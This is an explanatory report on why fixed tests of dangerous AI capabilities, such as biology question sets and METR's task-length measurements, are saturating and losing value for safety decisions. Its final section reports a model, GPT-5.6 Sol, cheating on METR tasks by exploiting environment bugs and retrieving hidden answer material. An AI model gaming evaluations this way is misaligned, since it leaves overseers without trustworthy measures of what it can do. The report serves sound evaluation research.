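# Why fixed tests of dangerous AI capabilities are losing reliability, and what is replacing them

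## How a low test score came to count as evidence of safety

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers give the model questions or tasks from fields such as virology, chemistry or computer hacking and compare its results with those of people. Much of the work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. From about 2023 until early 2025, a developer could point to a model's poor results as a reason to release it with ordinary protections.

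The cheapest kind of evaluation is the fixed test, also called a benchmark or a task suite. It is a set of questions or tasks written once and given to many models, with no human user involved. An example is a list of 300 multiple-choice questions on laboratory methods, marked by a computer. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of the biological-risk evaluations Anthropic reported for its models, compared with 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind.

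A high score on such a test is not necessarily cause for alarm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a model's skill as dangerous once it weakens something that was holding a particular person back. The same model may therefore add a great deal for a lone novice and very little for a state laboratory, which already has the staff and equipment the novice lacks. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. If 30 people in 100 finish a task with the internet and 40 in 100 finish it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

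### Who tests, and what a result sets in motion

Developers test their own models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test them, as do outside groups including SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and METR, a Berkeley non-profit that focuses on models acting autonomously. Ho and Berg point out that developers have a reason to test lightly or report little, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay a release. Outside groups lack that motive, but they often cannot access the newest models before release.

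AI companies' safety policies tie test scores to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which stronger safeguards become due. A company might set one at the point where a model could give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to build a biological weapon. A model past that point would need filters on its answers and better protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

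The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is unusually explicit about how low scores are used as evidence of safety. Anthropic first asked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. That meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of new methods for getting more out of a model. If so, staff had to argue, ideally within about a month, that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. They needed a map of the most likely routes to harm, tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it, and a forecast of how far scores might rise before the next round of testing.

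If staff could not make that case, Anthropic promised to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, the company conceded that it might, for a substantial period, be unable to show either that a model was close to a threshold or that it was safely below it.

The two best-known policies have moved away from treating a low test score as evidence of safety. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on arguments made in Risk Reports and acknowledges that the company cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The older reasoning is still the place to start, because everything that replaced it addresses one of its weaknesses.

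### The rule-out, premise by premise

A rule-out is the inference from a low score to the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It goes like this:

1. The dangerous task needs some skill, S, which the people one is worried about do not already have.
2. The test measures S, or something easier than S.
3. The model fails the test, although the testers made a serious effort to bring out its full ability.
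4. So the model cannot help those people with the dangerous task.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a fuller version, called the "inability argument", which adds that the model should fail even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and should stay incapable for as long as it is in use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and the nuclear and aviation industries already use them. Late in 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues) observed that developers were relying largely on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes the same observation. Inability arguments are attractive because if a model cannot help with a weapon at all, nobody has to prove that its filters hold or that it will refuse when asked.

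The claim that the task needs S depends on someone having thought through the ways to cause harm. In their worked example on hacking, Goemans and colleagues begin with the least demanding attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help a non-expert with those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This is sensible, but it does not protect against a route that nobody listed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such gaps are extremely likely in current practice. The clause about what people already have also matters, because an expert who has S may benefit from a model that lacks it. Evidence that a model cannot help novices therefore does not apply to experts.

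Testers cannot ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as working out why a routine laboratory experiment failed. For a low score to rule out a dangerous capability, the proxy must be no harder than the real task. Otherwise a model could fail the test and still have the skills an attacker needs. Goemans and colleagues would therefore like pass marks to be calibrated on people of known skill who have only internet search to help them. They also warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks on which the model happens to do badly.

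Specialists argue mostly about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, training or a skilled user. For example, testers might let a model run its own code and try again after an error, when the first test allowed it a single typed answer. Such changes can raise scores a lot. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to find and exploit one type of software flaw. It succeeded in 5% of cases at first. After another team gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with repeated attempts.

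Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its limit. OpenAI acknowledges this in its 2025 framework, saying that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

Ruling out misuse doesn't require an upper bound on the model's capabilities, so that objection doesn't defeat every rule-out. Testers only have to get more out of the model than the attackers in question could. They start with an advantage because they can use a version without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle and think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they doubt that evaluators can match a state. The advantage disappears if someone steals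 or publishes the weights.

It is unclear how far companies use their advantage. Only OpenAI has promised to test versions of its models trained specially for a dangerous task, according to *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, and there is little evidence that it keeps the promise. So it looked defensible to conclude from careful testing that a model would not give novices dangerous help, but there was never much evidence for the same conclusion about a well-funded programme.

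### Why the argument does not run backwards

When a model passes, the test no longer gives a reason to think it cannot help, but the rest of the dangerous task remains untested. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay from August 2024, gives the example of a model that correctly diagnoses an expert's failed experiment. A layperson might not know what to ask the model, or might lack the tacit knowledge to act on its answer. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice or by watching others. Someone who has never used a pipette, for example, can contaminate a sample while following perfect advice. "If an AI fails, it's probably safe", according to the essay, but a success leaves the matter unclear. Ho and Berg reached the same view of biology benchmarks a year later, calling good scores "highly ambiguous".

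An example with invented numbers shows how failing the test can be much stronger evidence of safety than passing it is of danger. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Dangerous models pass the test 98% of the time, which makes 98 passes and 2 fails. Harmless models pass 10% of the time, which makes 90 passes and 810 fails. Of the 812 models that fail, 2 are dangerous, so a fail cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.25%, a factor of forty. Of the 188 that pass, 98 are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance to about 52%.

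If AI then progresses until harmless models pass 95% of the time, there are 953 passes, 98 of them from dangerous models. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is now about 10%, the same as before the test.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% | 52% |
| 95% | 4.3% | 10.3% |

In general, if *h* is the share of harmless models that pass, the chance of danger after a pass is (0.98 × 0.10) / (0.98 × 0.10 + *h* × 0.90). As *h* rises to 0.98, that chance falls back to 10%, and a pass no longer provides any information. A fail would still be mildly reassuring in the second row of the table, but fewer than one model in twenty fails. This is called saturation. A fixed test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them or supports a rule-out, as when every new model gets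 97 or 98 questions right out of 100.

Weak elicitation makes a fail less reliable as evidence of safety. In the earlier example, only 10% of harmless models pass the test. If clumsy testers get a pass out of 70% of the dangerous models instead of 98%, 30 of the 840 fails come from dangerous models. The chance that a model is dangerous after a fail is then 3.6%, about fourteen times the earlier figure, and no one could detect the increase from the scores alone.

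The safest way to rule out a dangerous ability is to use a test much easier than the dangerous task, because failing it leaves little doubt that the model can't do the task. But models also pass such a test soonest through ordinary progress, possibly long before any of them is dangerous. Developers responded by writing harder tests as models passed the old ones. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* warned that models might match experts on every existing test as early as 2025 or 2026, while decision-makers still found the evidence too thin to justify costly measures. Roughly this happened in biology. According to an essay on METR's website, models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so benchmarks alone are no longer enough to judge the risk. The phrase "cannot rule out" has become a working term in company announcements, including OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier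 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which concerns the hacking ability of a model it had yet to release.

Stronger evidence has to cover more of the dangerous task, which makes it slower and more expensive to collect. Question sets provide the weakest evidence. Next come agent tasks, in which the model works through a long job by itself with software tools. In biology, these jobs stay in silico, meaning entirely on a computer. Text-based human studies add a user, who writes a plan or answers questions with or without the model's help. The better ones are randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to what each group received. These trials need a control group that works without the AI model. In a trial of 100 people, this might be 50 who get a web browser and no chatbot. If both groups do equally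 well, the task may be worryingly easy, but the model is not the reason. The strongest evidence comes from trials in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and biological samples, because participants have to carry out the physical work as well as plan it. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* sketches the most demanding version, in which non-experts each get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have AI mentors and half have only the internet. Even for that trial, the essay leaves open what result should count as alarming, including whether a success rate of 5% would be enough to justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

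## Biology question sets that models now answer better than experts

In early 2023, AI models scored below human experts on most public biology question sets. By June 2025 they scored higher than experts on most of them, as Ho and Berg showed by plotting successive models' scores against those of experts. Models had little room left to improve on LAB-Bench and WMDP, two of the sets developers used most. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best model scored about twice the experts' average and still got more than half the questions wrong. This test is the best one for examining what a high score means, because it is the hardest of these sets and the closest to the skills that worry biosecurity researchers.

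### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help troubleshoot virology experiments. According to TakeOverBench's score-tracking page, *Biological weapons development*, each of the test's 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. An invented example might describe cells that looked healthy on Monday but had come loose from their dish by Wednesday, then ask which of several changes to the procedure would help.

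The set covers topics such as isolating viruses, growing tissue and altering genes. According to SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it targets virology methods useful for both legitimate and harmful work, and leaves out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. The question writers looked for knowledge, including tacit knowledge, that a competent laboratory worker needs but is unlikely to find through a web search. Other experts then reviewed the questions.

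In the format SecureBio recommends, a question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and none of the others. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options. Ho and Berg note that this format is harder for models than either ordinary multiple choice or a written answer.

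Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access and questions only from their own specialties. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team. Later models have scored much higher. The highest score in the table below comes from *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A system card, or model card, is the testing and safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

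| Who took the test | Model released or tested | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | | 22.1% | Ho and Berg |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19% | TakeOverBench |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | Ho and Berg |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 57.4% | *Section 2* |

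The best score rose by about 25 points in the eleven months to April 2025 and by about 14 points over roughly the next year. Some of that slowdown could come from differences between testers, who may not have used the same settings. SecureBio also compared GPT-5.5 separately with each expert who had taken the test, and it beat all of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to do so.

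SecureBio gives the GPT-5.5 score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3. The margin is narrow because SecureBio asked the model the same questions at least ten times. The margin appears to cover only the variation between those runs. The usual formula for sampling error suggests that the score could easily have differed by three points with another 322 questions of the same kind. Small gaps between models on the VCT are therefore weak evidence that one model is better at virology in general.

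Practising virologists scored only 22% on the VCT, so a score on the test can't directly measure whether someone can do the work. Strict marking partly explains the low score, because an expert who judges four statements correctly and one wrongly gets no credit for the question. Some questions are also so specialised that, according to Ho and Berg, they approach the limits of expert consensus.

Ho and Berg think that when a model answers questions in a specialist's own field better than the specialist, it lends special credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs. They are nevertheless wary of inferring uplift from any test with a fixed list of answers. Their caution is reasonable. Cai describes the VCT as limited because it measures only a single exchange, and the question writer supplies the information needed to solve the problem. A novice would first have to work out what to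 ask. This extra step seems to hurt performance even on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described the VCT as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, which could be the ceiling only if more than half the questions were faulty. Later scores confirmed that models had room to improve. The VCT also still separates the best models, so it is not saturated by the criterion used in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

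But Anthropic had a point about safety decisions. A developer needs a low score to rule out a dangerous capability, and a score double that of the virologists is hardly low. By 2025 the VCT could no longer support rule-outs, though it was still a good way to compare models.

SecureBio has since written more sets on the same pattern. One covers the everyday methods of molecular biology, and another covers work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. A third, World Class Bio, has 96 questions that require knowledge only a handful of people have, and its written answers are marked against a rubric. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the first set, 64.7% on the second and 53.2% on World Class Bio. It outscored the experts on all three, except for one person who had answered only two questions on World Class Bio.

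Refusals make these newer scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer more than 90% of the questions about high-concern pathogens, but it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest. If SecureBio had marked every refusal as wrong, one of the most knowledgeable models would have looked like one of the weakest. Dropping the refusals can also skew the score, because the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it declines. A low score is unreliable under either method, so a tester who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

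### LAB-Bench and WMDP

FutureHouse wrote the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, or LAB-Bench, to see whether models could be useful research assistants. Developers usually run four parts of it in safety testing. SeqQA tests whether a model can work with biological sequences, FigQA whether it can interpret figures, and Cloning Scenarios whether it can plan DNA cloning. ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. All four are multiple choice in the original benchmark.

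ProtocolQA shows that a sensible test of research skill can be a poor test of danger. It inserts errors into published protocols and asks models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, since it is public. A model that fails ProtocolQA might therefore be no less useful to an attacker than one that passes, so a low score can't be relied on to rule out danger. LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, covers biology in general and does not focus on methods that could cause harm.

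The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers topics closer to weapons but further from laboratory work. It includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg say that many of the questions resemble a science quiz, and suggest that this is because researchers wrote the set mainly to develop "unlearning", a way of removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. A long list of separate facts is useful for that purpose, but it is a weak proxy for the ability to build a weapon, because a person can know many facts about a pathogen without being able to grow it.

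Both sets were largely saturated by June 2025. On WMDP this says little more than that models know what is in the textbooks.

The clearest exception is a variant of ProtocolQA. OpenAI removed the answer options, so a model has to work out what is wrong with the protocol and explain it in writing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026, scored 43.8%, against an expert baseline of 54%. OpenAI kept the test in its system card for GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.3 Codex, so the gap may already have closed.

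Multiple-choice options can make protocol troubleshooting much easier, because a test-taker can check each listed error against the protocol instead of reading all of it without knowing what to look for. A person in a laboratory has no such list. But removing the options doesn't reliably make a test harder. On the VCT, the written-answer version is easier for models than the version that requires identifying every correct statement. Whether models beat experts at protocol troubleshooting can therefore depend on the question format.

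### What eight developers reported

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had published about how they tested for biological risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had reported running such tests, though Meta gave almost no detail. The other four, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing on whether they had run any.

The benchmark shares given earlier come from small counts. Four of the ten evaluations Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 were benchmarks, as were two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One more human study at OpenAI would have cut its share from 50% to 40%. The counts also depend on how the tests are grouped. Ho and Berg, for example, counted the four parts of LAB-Bench as a single evaluation.

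One analysis concluded that the public benchmarks for biological risk were "essentially entirely saturated", but elsewhere it made an exception for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The exception is correct, because models' VCT scores have risen substantially since then.

Developers had reasons to keep running saturated tests. Reusing a benchmark takes much less effort than building a new evaluation, and it lets outsiders compare models from different companies, which private tests don't allow. Ho and Berg give the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as capable as Claude Opus 4 overall. Nobody outside the companies could say how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's private test of planning a biological attack.

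Even on the public sets, readers often can't tell how a developer got its score. *STREAM* sets out 23 criteria for what a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with those criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to its ProtocolQA test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any of its tests. Secrecy can explain only some of the omissions, because for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one developer published some or all of the information and so evidently thought it safe to release.

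The same sets remain in use. xAI had published no biology results by June 2025, but its 2026 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has sections on the VCT, WMDP, LAB-Bench and an open-ended ProtocolQA. Of these, WMDP and LAB-Bench were already saturated by June 2025, and the open-ended ProtocolQA may have been.

### Why question sets wear out

The most obvious cause is that once models get nearly everything right, a test has little left to measure. Item response theory, which comes from psychometrics (the study of how to measure abilities from test answers), makes this precise. It starts from the idea that questions differ in how much they reveal about the test taker. Ai2, an AI research institute, explains that some questions are harder than others and some better distinguish strong performers from weak ones.

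In the two-parameter form of the theory, each question has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model has an ability, θ, on the same scale as the difficulty. The chance *P* that it answers correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. As ability rises past that point, *P* climbs steeply and then flattens near 100%. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) fitted this form to students' answers and notes that highly discriminating questions best separate students whose ability is close to the question's difficulty.

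Suppose *a* is 1 and a new model's ability is half a unit higher than the old one's. The new model gets 62% on questions the old model got right 50% of the time, and about 97% on questions the old model got right 95% of the time. The same improvement in ability adds twelve points in the first case but only two near the ceiling, and a tester could easily mistake a two-point gain for noise.

Statisticians measure the value of a question by its information, the amount it contributes to a precise estimate of ability. In the two-parameter form the information is

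*I* = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

For a question with a 50% chance of a correct answer, *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. At 95%, it is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, which is 19% as much. The table compares questions with the same discrimination.

| Chance of a correct answer | *P*(1 − *P*) | Questions needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
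| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

A test of 100 questions that a model gets right 95% of the time is therefore about as informative as 19 well-chosen questions. A developer could in principle make up the difference by asking five times as many easy questions, but would need 25 times as many once models reach 99%.

Multiple choice makes this worse, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) accounts for this with a third parameter, a guessing floor, which is 25% for a question with four options and zero for a written answer. With a floor of 25%, a question whose difficulty exactly matches a model's ability has an information value of 0.15 instead of 0.25 when *a* is 1. WMDP and the original LAB-Bench lose much more information to guessing than the VCT does.

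Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can earn through knowledge alone. If the key is wrong on 5 questions in 100, a model that knows everything scores 95, and a model can reach 97 only by making some of the same mistakes as the question writers. Rankings near the top then partly reflect which models share those mistakes. A faulty key also makes a capable model look less capable than it is, which in a safety test is more dangerous than overstating its ability.

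Models still score well below the point where errors in the answer key would limit their results on the VCT. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the key's answers were wrong, a perfect model would be marked right on about 290 of the 322 questions, while Claude Mythos Preview got about 185. But nobody knows the actual maximum score. On questions at the edge of what experts agree about, a disagreement between a model and the key could mean that either is wrong. As models improve, the key is more likely to be the one that is wrong, and checking it takes up the time of the same few specialists who wrote the questions.

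Leakage, by contrast, raises scores. LAB-Bench and WMDP are on the open web, and developers train models on huge amounts of web text. A model may have seen the questions and their answers, so a good score could reflect memory. Exact copies are fairly easy to filter out of training data, but a forum post that discusses a question in different words is harder to catch. Outsiders can't easily tell leakage from progress, since both raise the score.

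VCT questions are less exposed. The major developers share the set through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an Anthropic system card quoted by TakeOverBench. The questions could still leak, because every company that runs the test has to receive them. But a model that had memorised the answers would be unlikely to get more than 40% of them wrong. Leakage makes a model look more capable than it is, so it leads to false alarms more often than to missed dangers. It also spoils a test that may have taken experts months to write.

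Replacing questions that models already answer well gets harder as models improve. A useful new question has to be too hard for the best models and still have an answer that people can verify. When models were worse than graduate students, any good biologist could write one. Now that models outscore specialists in their own fields, few people can write such questions, and those people may not agree on the answers.

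Anthropic tried to get round this with BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 questions about real biological data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, the answers come from facts about the data that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. For example, the scientists who collected a tissue sample know which organ it came from, so a model's answer can be checked against their records even if no expert could have worked it out from the data. Each question writer also had to submit an analysis showing that the data contained enough signal to find the answer.

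Even with these precautions, Anthropic had to throw out four questions because of flawed wording. No expert correctly answered 23 of the remaining 99, with up to five experts trying each question. Anthropic doesn't know whether those 23 are extremely hard or impossible. Claude Mythos Preview answered 29.6% of them correctly, compared with 82.6% of the 76 that at least one expert had solved. When it solved one of the 23, it typically did so in only one or two of five attempts, whereas on the other 76 it usually got all five right or all five wrong.

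This approach suits bioinformatics, where the correct answer is often on record before anyone writes the question. In laboratory troubleshooting, by contrast, when experts disagree about a proposed fix, someone may have to run the experiment to confirm that it works. Cai expects that tests beyond the level of human experts will require "a new set of tools". In an essay on the decline of classic benchmarks, Epoch AI recommends aiming well above expert ability and judging AI systems the way professions already judge their own members' work, for instance by seeing whether a system could win a best-paper award at a conference. That would produce messier evidence and far fewer data points than a list of 300 questions.

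### The questions that still separate models

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published by RAND in August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed biology benchmarks task by task to learn what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but that a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still distinguished between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks.

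An overall score can hide this kind of change. A hypothetical benchmark has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Last year's model answers 78 easy and 4 hard questions correctly, scoring 82%. This year's model answers 79 and 12, scoring 91%. The overall score rises by nine points, while the success rate on the hard questions triples from 20% to 60%. Someone who had dismissed the benchmark as saturated would have missed that improvement.

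The RAND finding is a good reason to publish results question by question, or at least by level of difficulty. That breakdown would also help readers interpret the VCT average of 52%. The average could mean that most questions are close to the level of current models, which would make the test very informative. It could equally mean that every leading model gets the same half right and the same half wrong, in which case the test would hardly separate them.

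Questions are hard to sort in this way when nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that the estimate of such a question's difficulty tends towards infinity, so testers can tell only that it is very easy or very hard for the models tested. This is more likely when few models are tested, and there are far fewer leading models than the thousands of students who might sit a school exam. Testers have a reason to keep questions that every model fails today, because some may become the most useful ones next year.

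A single ability score may also combine several skills. VCT questions often include images, so a model could improve its score by getting better at reading photographs without learning any virology. SecureBio also runs a text-only version, which helps separate the two skills. Ai2's BenchMIRT addresses the problem more generally with a form of item response theory that estimates several abilities at once.

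Testers can also spend less effort on questions that reveal nothing about a model's ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examines computerised adaptive testing, in which a program updates its estimate of a model's ability after each answer, then picks the question that would best refine that estimate. A strong model would soon stop getting easy questions. However, this method can't supply hard questions when a set has none left.

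*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether a model's ability on unsaturated questions can be predicted from transcripts of its correct answers to saturated ones. The study sorts questions into these two groups using the three most capable models from one half-year, then measures each model's ability on the unsaturated group alone. Two students who both get full marks on an easy exam may have reached their answers differently, and the hope is that the same is true of models. If this works, a developer could learn something from an old test even when a model answers every question correctly.

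The remaining hard questions do little to help rule out a dangerous capability, which works best with a test easier than the dangerous task. On sets such as the VCT, they distinguish among models that already outscore the experts, and a model that gets most of them wrong may still know far more than a novice needs. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". That caution is appropriate, because the connection between the measured gains and what a person could do in a laboratory is still only argued for, and more questions of the same kind won't settle it.

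## Task suites for autonomy and hacking that ran out of hard tasks

Fixed tests have also stopped working outside biology. Developers and governments want to know whether a model can complete long projects, such as AI research, by itself and whether it can break into computer networks. A quiz can't measure either ability, so testers use agent tasks. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limits of two of the best-known suites, one from METR and one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

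### How METR measures ability in hours

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours.

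METR first times people on each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish each task as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

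The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In the formula below, *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance *P* that the model succeeds is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

This is the item response curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 1. The model then succeeds 73% of the time on one-hour tasks, 27% on four-hour tasks and about 5% on sixteen-hour tasks. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is about 46 minutes.

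The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can keep working, though people often confuse the two. On tasks they can do, models are usually several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model gets every two-hour task right half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about another third and had mixed results on the rest.

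METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. For models, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute tasks, measured by how long they take people. Outside that range, METR's assumption held up fairly well. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

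### Too few long tasks, and too few people to time them

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, to estimate that horizon. For a model with a true horizon of 20 hours, nearly all the tasks are shorter than that, so the estimate depends heavily on a few long ones. If the model always failed one of the five longest tasks and a small repair to the task let it succeed every time, its success rate on those five would rise by 20 percentage points. With 50 tasks in the group, a similar repair would raise the rate by two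 points.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. The current version of the suite, which METR (2026) released in January, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. For the others it relies on experts' estimates or times from quality checks. Measuring more would be expensive. Having three experts attempt each of ten 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts would probably fail.

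Those failures matter because METR averages only successful attempts. If two people give up on a task after ten hours and a third finishes in six, the recorded time is six hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR, however, thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as a regular employee would. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

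ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people. This changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 16 hours might really be at 7 or 37. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has reached a particular level, which is what a capability threshold depends on.

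A time horizon of a few minutes was good evidence that a model couldn't carry out a research project by itself. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" doesn't rule that out, because the upper end of the estimate would have to be low enough, and for Claude Mythos Preview it was longer than a working week.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

A month later METR ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it got hold of hidden material containing the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same supporting software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

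| How detected cheating counts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

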